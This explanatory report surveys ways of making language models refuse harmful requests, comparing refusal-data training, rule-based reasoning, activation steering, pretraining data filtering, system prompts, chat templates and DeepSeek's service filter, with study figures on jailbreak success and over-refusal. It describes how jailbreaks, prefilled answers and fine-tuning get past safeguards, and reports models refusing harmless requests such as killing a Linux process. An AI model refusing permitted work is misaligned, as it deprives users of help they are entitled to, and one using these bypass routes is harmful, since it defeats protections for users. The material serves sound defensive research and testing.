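Better reasoning seems to explain much of the resistance to attack. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues had R1 answer requests from the same pool without special instructions and kept only the answers that a filter marked safe. The stronger attack still succeeded 54% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model trained on these answers. Averaged over four models, it succeeded 63% of the time with the baseline data and 13% with the improved data.

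The main problem was a pattern called weak vacillation, in which the chain of thought rejects the harmful core of a request but considers going along with the rest, for example by playing the character the user asked for. The filter accepted such answers because they contain nothing harmful. In a test with 250 examples per model, removing every other risky pattern left attack success at about 45%, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered it to 21%.

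Filtering out all the risky examples would have left only 6.6% of the data. It was more efficient to instruct R1 to refuse immediately, without looking for other ways to satisfy the request. The reasoning can also be short, since examples with less than half as much text worked about as well. Removing it altogether was less effective. With a fixed refusal and an empty chain of thought, the stronger attack still succeeded 64% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model. On Qwen3-14B, the same approach cut the rate to 2%, but the model's coding score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

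### Reasons instead of stock refusals

Safety examples can give reasons for refusing even when the assistant doesn't write a chain of thought. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They varied only the answers to the harmful prompts, which contained a stock refusal, a reason for declining, or both. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Its last column is an average over four benchmarks that include jailbreaks.

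| Content of the safety answers | Harmless look-alikes answered | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbreak-style requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 48% | 3% | 25% |
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 2% | 21% |
| Reason | 71% | 2% | 20% |

The reduction in over-refusal did not weaken resistance to jailbreaks. Reasons that named the requested action reduced over-refusal further, and the model then answered 80% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Safety was slightly weaker on another set of plain harmful requests, where compliance rose from 2% with both parts to 6% with reasons alone.

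This probably happens because a fixed phrase ties refusals to individual words. In one experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to answers whose prompts contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, such as those about photography, compared with 88% when no stock refusals were added. Other keywords were mostly unaffected.

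Starting every safety answer with the same polite opening increased over-refusal, even when the opening didn't mention safety. This fits the shallow alignment account, in which most of the learning happens in the opening tokens. If those tokens are always the same, the model can learn to produce them in response to surface features of the prompt. A reason that depends on the request gives the model more to learn from. However, the jailbreak benchmarks were fixed collections, so the study can't show how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts.

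### Reasoning over written rules

Another way to improve coverage is to train the model to apply general rules, which should extend to unfamiliar requests better than memorised refusals do. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, used for the GPT-OSS models, is based on this idea. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, developed a version in which the model generates its own examples:

1. The model receives a request with five safety rules and five rules about being helpful, and reasons about them before answering. Some chains of thought begin with a flawed passage, taken from what the original model wrote without the rules, so the model has to notice the problem and correct it.
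2. If the model fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and the reasoning may contain errors.
3. A separate classifier keeps refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on these examples without training it to produce the flawed passages. The new model then writes the examples for the next round.

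Each round started with 5,000 safety prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones. After two rounds, Wu and colleagues tested two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models on six collections of jailbreaks, without showing the models the rules. They applied STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1's method to the same models for comparison.

| Training | Safe under attack, R1 student | Over-refusal, R1 student | Safe under attack, Qwen3-14B | Over-refusal, Qwen3-14B |
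|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| STAR-1 | 56.6% | 15.0% | 62.5% | 15.9% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 84.2% | 21.7% | 86.2% | 23.3% |
| One round with rules | 81.1% | 11.6% | 87.4% | 14.0% |
| STAR-S | 93.6% | 11.6% | 95.8% | 14.1% |

The 95.8% is the mean of the six published scores for Qwen3-14B; Wu and colleagues report 94.2% in their summary. General abilities changed by half a point or less on average. STAR-1 had far fewer examples than STAR-S, so part of the gap between them may come from the number of examples.

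A single round of training on examples written with the rules, without flawed passages or hints, produced most of the improvement. The extra steps in STAR-S helped most against unfamiliar forms of attack. On one collection of disguised requests, the R1 student answered safely 61% of the time after the single round and 90% after STAR-S. Removing the rules about being helpful raised over-refusal by four to five points and barely changed safety.

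STAR-S also did slightly better than training on examples from larger models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, so a small team may not need a stronger model to generate its training examples. But all the attacks were fixed in advance, and one collection of them came from the same source as the training prompts. STAR-S would probably do worse against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Strengthening refusals the model already has

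In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used even less data, just 100 harmful prompts with no example answers. They first compared the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal. Adding this direction at every step produced a teacher model that refused nearly everything, including at least 95% of harmless instructions.

Copying that teacher completely would ruin the model, so they selected the 50 tokens whose probabilities the refusal direction raised most consistently. The student then wrote eight answers to each harmful prompt, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's for those tokens only:

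L = Σ_{v in S} p_student(v) × log [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

where S is the set of 50 tokens. When Li and colleagues looked only at the first token of each refusal, S contained words such as "Sorry". With the first seven tokens, it also included words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which belong to the reasons for refusing.

Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate across seven sets of harmful questions fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while its general score went from 68.9 to 69.2. Qwen3-4B's attack success rate fell from 2.9% to 0.9%. Llama 3.2 3B improved less, from 5.3% to 4.1%, and Llama 3 8B barely improved. The models refused fewer than 4% of ordinary instructions, but these were not harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

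The low starting rates show that most of the test questions were easy to refuse. Li and colleagues also didn't use attacks that adapt to the model, so the study is better evidence that refusals can improve without a safety tax than that they will hold up against jailbreaks. The method requires a model that already refuses, which rules out most base models. Small errors in the setup can make the trained model much less safe. When Li and colleagues chose the tokens from the normal Llama 3 8B's answers instead of the teacher's refusals, attack success on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

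### Removing the knowledge instead

A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge to answer, so an attack that defeats the refusal can expose all of it. Developers can try to limit this risk by removing dangerous material from the training data. If the model never learned that material, it may agree to help and still give a useless answer.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dangerous biology. A keyword search cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents, and the developer could either check the rest with a small classifier or discard them. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, whereas earlier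 safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps.

Filtering could add nearly a fifth to the cost of training a small model, even though the classifier used only 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. By the earlier formula, training a model of this size on 550 billion tokens takes roughly 16,000 GPU-hours, or $32,000. The share falls for larger models trained on the same text, because the filtering costs the same.

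O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. None of their defences withstood an attack that combined supplied information with further training. Filtering also can't prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening message.

Removing dangerous material from training works less well when a dangerous skill overlaps with a useful one. In October 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, while a version trained with that material scored 90.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases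 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase over that model.

Much of the remaining skill probably came from general training in coding. Some may also have carried over from Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot probably removed the material only from the later training. The test measured hacking ability, not how readily the model refuses.

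### What a small team can afford

Few small teams pretrain their own models, so filtering is mostly useful to them for cleaning the data they add later. Almost anyone can afford to train on better safety examples. By the earlier formula, training a 14-billion-parameter model for three passes over 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about an hour on one GPU. Even if real training takes three times as long, two rounds would cost about $13, plus the cost of generating and checking the examples.

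The cheapest improvement is to rewrite the examples a team already has, replacing stock refusals with short reasons that name the problem in each request. The team can then add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since adding 100 to 1,000 safety examples made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' study. After that, it can put some of the harmful requests into several known forms of jailbreak and add a few hundred recovery examples. The team should restrict access to the recovery examples because they contain parts of harmful answers. For a reasoning model, one round of examples written with safety and helpfulness rules is a good start, and the team can add the flawed passages and hints later if tests show a need for them.

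To find out whether the new content helped, the team needs a control model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals. The team should also keep at least one type of attack out of the training data and use it only for testing, because a model can learn to recognise the types it was trained on. Besides the adaptive attacks in the standard procedure, tests of an open-weight model should check whether it still refuses when its response already begins with part of a harmful answer, using openings of different lengths. If the failure rate climbs steeply after the first few tokens, the refusals are shallow.

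The test's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones should come from a different benchmark than those used in training. If the team has also removed dangerous material, it should test the model's knowledge separately, with and without relevant documents in the prompt, because a refusal rate can't show whether the knowledge is gone.

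## System prompts, chat templates and filters around the model

A company can change how a deployed model responds to harmful requests without retraining its weights. The company writes the system prompt, formats each conversation with a chat template, and can put a service filter around the model. These measures are cheap, so they look attractive for a model with little safety training.

### How a system prompt changes refusals

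A language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the text before that token. Putting a system prompt s before the request x changes the probability of an answer y from π(y | x) to π(y | s, x), without changing the weights. A prompt that describes a careful assistant makes a refusal more likely. This can work even on a base model. Adding a short introduction raised Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100%.

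But the user's message is part of the same text, and it may contradict the system prompt. Developers therefore train models on conversations in which the two conflict and the correct answer follows the system prompt. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces this training to Wallace and colleagues (2024), who applied it to GPT-3.5 using synthetic conflicts. The training doesn't always work. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can still give the user's request so much weight internally that it overrides the safety instruction. *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends training models so that users cannot disable the safety rules or redefine the model's role.

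A low-cost recipe may include little of this training, because maths and coding problems rarely come with a system prompt that contradicts the user. Reasoning training can also make a model worse at following instructions in general. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 58.6% on a test of precise formatting instructions, while R1-Zero, after reinforcement learning alone, scored 46.6%. R1 scored 83.3%, which DeepSeek attributes partly to instruction data in the later training stages. This is only indirect evidence about system prompts, because the test doesn't measure whether a model puts the system prompt ahead of the user.

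### The safety prompts of 2023

Meta originally recommended a system prompt for its Llama 2 chat models that asks for helpful, honest and unbiased answers without harmful or illegal content (reprinted in *JailbreakBench*, 2024). Mistral AI recommended a shorter system prompt of the same kind for Mistral 7B. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with this system prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in a test. The paper doesn't report how many it declined without the system prompt, so the result doesn't show how much the system prompt helped.

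In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared models' responses with and without each developer's safety prompt. They labelled responses to 250 harmless and 200 harmful requests by hand, counting a response as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing with answering.

| Model | Safety prompt | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
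| Llama 2 70B | No | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |

Even without the system prompt, Llama 2 refused nearly all the harmful requests, so adding the prompt mostly caused over-refusal. Llama 2's developers stopped recommending the prompt after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticized it. Mistral 7B benefited much more because Mistral AI had released it without moderation. Even with the prompt, Mistral 7B fully complied with seven harmful requests, and its refusals were inconsistent. For example, it declined to justify discrimination against some groups but not others.

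The safety prompts also made ordinary answers slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.84 to 6.58 with its own prompt and to 6.38 with Llama 2's. When they asked how to kill a Linux process, Llama 2 13B refused with its safety prompt and answered correctly without it.

### Refusing more or judging better

A system prompt can raise the refusal rate by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just by making it more willing to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two effects. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

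d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more of both.

Applying these formulas to the full refusals in the 2023 results, with the usual correction for rates near 0 or 1, suggests that the safety prompt affected the two models differently. With the prompt, Llama 2's d′ fell from 3.0 to 2.7 and its c from −0.4 to −1.1, so the model refused more readily but was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Mistral 7B's d′ rose from 1.6 to 2.4, so the prompt seems to have made it better at telling them apart, but the 1.6 is uncertain because it depends on only two full refusals of harmless requests.

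Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 72 system prompts on 13 models, using plain requests. The ten open-weight models answered 850 requests per prompt, while the other three, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered samples of only 28 to 30 for this analysis. On average, c was 0.55 with prompts that put answering first and 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first, and all 13 models showed a drop. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, roughly the average, this drop would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

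The prompts had much less effect on d′. It averaged 2.46 with prompts that put answering first and 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence, and most other differences were not statistically significant. Making the instructions more detailed lowered c further but didn't reliably change d′.

Differences between models were far larger. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had a d′ of 2.29, and the R1 student that DeepSeek trained from it had a d′ of 0.98, the lowest of the 13. To refuse 90% of the harmful requests, the Llama model would also have to refuse about 16% of the harmless ones, and the student about 62%. A system prompt could make the student refuse more harmful requests, but the student would then also refuse a very large share of harmless ones.

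The student's score may be somewhat too low. Gupta and Tanwisuth limited the open-weight models' responses to 512 tokens, so some chains of thought may have been cut off before the model could refuse. The automatic judge, a small model, agreed with a human rater on only 72 of 105 responses, although it matched 18 of 21 refusals. Still, these problems would have to be severe to explain a gap of 1.3 when the prompts moved d′ by about 0.2.

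### Safety prompts under attack

Safety prompts can help a lot against known jailbreaks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, 2026) compared two short safety prompts on harmful requests combined with six older public jailbreaks. One prompt gave the model the role of a safe assistant, and the other described safe answering as its task. The table shows the share of safe responses from Qwen3-8B.

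| Mode and requests | No safety prompt | Role prompt | Task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, AdvBench | 75.6% | 98.8% | 93.1% |
| After reasoning, AdvBench | 52.0% | 90.8% | 77.4% |
| Direct answer, HarmBench | 64.3% | 96.8% | 84.8% |
| After reasoning, HarmBench | 41.9% | 89.6% | 70.7% |

On AdvBench, the role prompt eliminated about 95% of unsafe responses when the model answered directly and 81% when it reasoned first. It may have done better than the task prompt because some of the jailbreaks assign the model a different role, which a role prompt directly contradicts.

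These gains don't conflict with Gupta and Tanwisuth's findings, because a refusal counts as safe and a prompt that only lowered c would therefore improve the scores in the table. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and the judge, Qwen3Guard, comes from the model's developer.

Adding example conversations after the safety prompt can undo some of the benefit. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the role prompt's AdvBench score fell from 90.8% to 85.8% with three ordinary examples, and to 77.6% with three examples of refusing harmful requests. Example refusals did help some of the older models that Wang and colleagues tested.

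The benefit can almost disappear when a request takes an unfamiliar form. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that accept images. Without a safety prompt, Qwen3-VL refused 46% to 89% of harmful questions about images, depending on the kind of harm, but only 5% to 15% of harmful requests to locate something in an image. This gap looks like the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. Safety prompts gave limited and inconsistent gains and left several models with low refusal rates. They also raised over-refusal, which reached 43.7% for Qwen3-VL on one set of harmless questions.

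### Why the chat template matters

A model receives a conversation as one piece of text. The chat template adds markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer begin and end. Each model family has its own markers, and developers normally use them throughout post-training. The model therefore learns to refuse in text that contains these markers, and may refuse less often without them.

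*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* tested three small aligned models with and without their chat templates. Without the template, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 11.6% to 17.8% for Gemma 2 2B, and from 17.7% to 33.9% for Qwen2.5 3B. A formatting mistake in the deployment software could therefore make a model much less safe without any change to its weights.

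According to the study's summary of earlier work, Lyu and colleagues (2024) found that models stayed safer if developers fine-tuned them with a task-style template and then tested them with a safety-oriented one.

The study extended this work to distillation. The researchers trained each small student model on about 15,000 harmless instructions, using both reference answers and the probabilities from a larger teacher in the same family. They did this once with the chat template and once without it, then tested every student with the template. The table shows attack success rates.

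| Student and test | Before distillation | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

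Distilling with the template was worse for safety in every row, plausibly because the markers make harmless training prompts look more like the harmful test prompts, so a model trained to always answer the first kind is more likely to answer the second. The model's internal activations fit this explanation. After distillation without the template, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was nearly the same as before (similarity 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means identical). With the template, the similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.75.

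The researchers suggest distilling without the template and deploying with it. However, students distilled without the template gained only 16% to 53% as much on the study's measure of usefulness as students distilled with it. The loss of refusals also reappeared when the researchers tested without the template, with Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rising from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0% after. The damage seems to follow the training format, so this method could protect a hosted service that always applies the template, but not a model that anyone can download and run in another format.

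The researchers also conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but their results suggest that the combination matters most. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. Some results are also erratic. For Llama, mixing the two formats equally gave a HarmBench rate of 23.1%, lower than either format alone. A developer should therefore test both formats on its own model and include refusal data whichever it uses.

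### DeepSeek's filter

A service filter works outside the model, so it can block a harmful answer even if the model doesn't refuse. The filter on DeepSeek's own service has two steps:

1. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in unsafe conversations.
2. If it finds a match, DeepSeek-V3 receives the question and answer together with a list of 11 safety standards. V3 explains its assessment and names any standards that the answer violates. The service then decides whether to retract the exchange.

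The keyword step saves money because V3 reads only the matching conversations. V3 doesn't need to be especially good at refusing harmful requests, since Yong and Bach's results showed that recognising harm is a different task.

Even a small model can filter prompts fairly well. Jiang and colleagues had Mistral 7B classify prompts as acceptable or not, on a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial prompts. Their figures imply that it let through about 0.6% of the adversarial prompts and wrongly rejected 4.4% of the ordinary ones. When simply asked to respond, the same model fully refused less than a quarter of the harmful requests in XSTest.

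The table compares R1's results on DeepSeek's 1,120 questions with and without the filter. The last column shows the remaining responses, which DeepSeek counts as safe and informative.

| Questions | Filter | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Plain | Yes | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| With jailbreak templates | No | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| With jailbreak templates | Yes | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

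The filter removed about two thirds of the unsafe answers to plain questions and 95% of those to jailbreaks. As a result, the filtered service gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain questions. Jailbreaks may produce more blatantly harmful answers, which are easier for V3 to recognise, and their longer prompts may be more likely to contain a keyword. The first of the 11 standards also contains a warning to V3 about jailbreaks.

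If the model gives unsafe answers at a rate a, and the filter stops a share f of them, the remaining rate is

a × (1 − f)

For R1 under attack, this is 85.9% × (1 − 0.95) ≈ 4.3%. The share f depends on both steps, because V3 only checks exchanges that contain a listed keyword. DeepSeek doesn't say how many unsafe answers each step missed. DeepSeek chose the questions, templates and keywords, so f could be much lower against an attacker who studies the filter and adapts.

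### What filtering costs users

The rejection rate was 87.3%, but most of the rejections replaced unsafe answers. On plain questions, rejections rose by 21.7 points while safe answers fell by 5.0 points, so about one in 14 safe answers became a rejection. Some users who had asked a sensitive question for a good reason lost a useful answer.

All of DeepSeek's questions were sensitive, so these results don't measure how often the filter interrupts ordinary users. Even a low error rate can affect many people if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 95 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones. Nurses, security staff and others whose work often involves alarming words would probably be blocked by mistake more often than other users.

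If the service shows text as the model writes it, the user can also read or copy a harmful answer before the review ends and the service retracts it. The service could avoid this by checking the keywords first and holding back the answer whenever it finds a match, but users whose answers are held back would wait longer.

### Can deployment measures replace safety training?

Filters can make up for much of a hosted model's vulnerability to jailbreaks. With the filter, R1's unsafe rate under the jailbreak templates was 4.3%, compared with 12.1% for OpenAI's o1 and 26.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figures for o1 and Claude include the effect of any filters on their own services. The filter also nearly eliminated the large gap between R1 and V3, whose rate fell to 2.3%. For a hosted model, a filter with a good reviewer may therefore be a better immediate fix than a longer system prompt, which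 mostly makes the model more willing to refuse.

Better refusals are still useful when a filter checks the model's answers. If the filter always missed 5% of unsafe answers, lowering the model's own unsafe rate from 86% to 36% would cut the rate of unsafe answers reaching the user from 4.3% to 1.8%. Refusal training is also a small one-off expense, whereas a filter adds a cost to every conversation it reviews.

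Deployment measures do not protect a model after someone downloads it, because that person chooses the system prompt, template and filter and can leave any of them out. An attacker would do so deliberately, but a company might omit the filter because it didn't know that the developer's test results depended on one. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service add a similar filter, but it can't enforce this. If a company omits the filter, the refusals trained into the weights may be its users' only protection.

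### An order of work for deployers

A deployer should begin with the model itself, because problems there are easy to miss once a filter is in place:

1. Compare the exact text that the software sends to the model with the developer's chat template. Repeat this check after software updates.
2. Test the model without a safety prompt or filter on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes.
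3. If it answers many plain harmful requests, add refusal data or choose another model.
4. Add a short safety prompt to the instructions that the product needs, then repeat the tests. Keep the safety prompt only if the reduction in harmful answers is worth the extra over-refusal. Test any example conversations separately.
5. Add a filter that checks both requests and answers. Record what each step catches and misses, and have people review a sample of the blocked conversations.
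6. Attack the complete service with methods that adapt to its answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* also recommends combining several jailbreak techniques, because combinations often work better than single ones.

A developer who releases the weights should publish the results from step 2 along with the template and any recommended prompt or filter.
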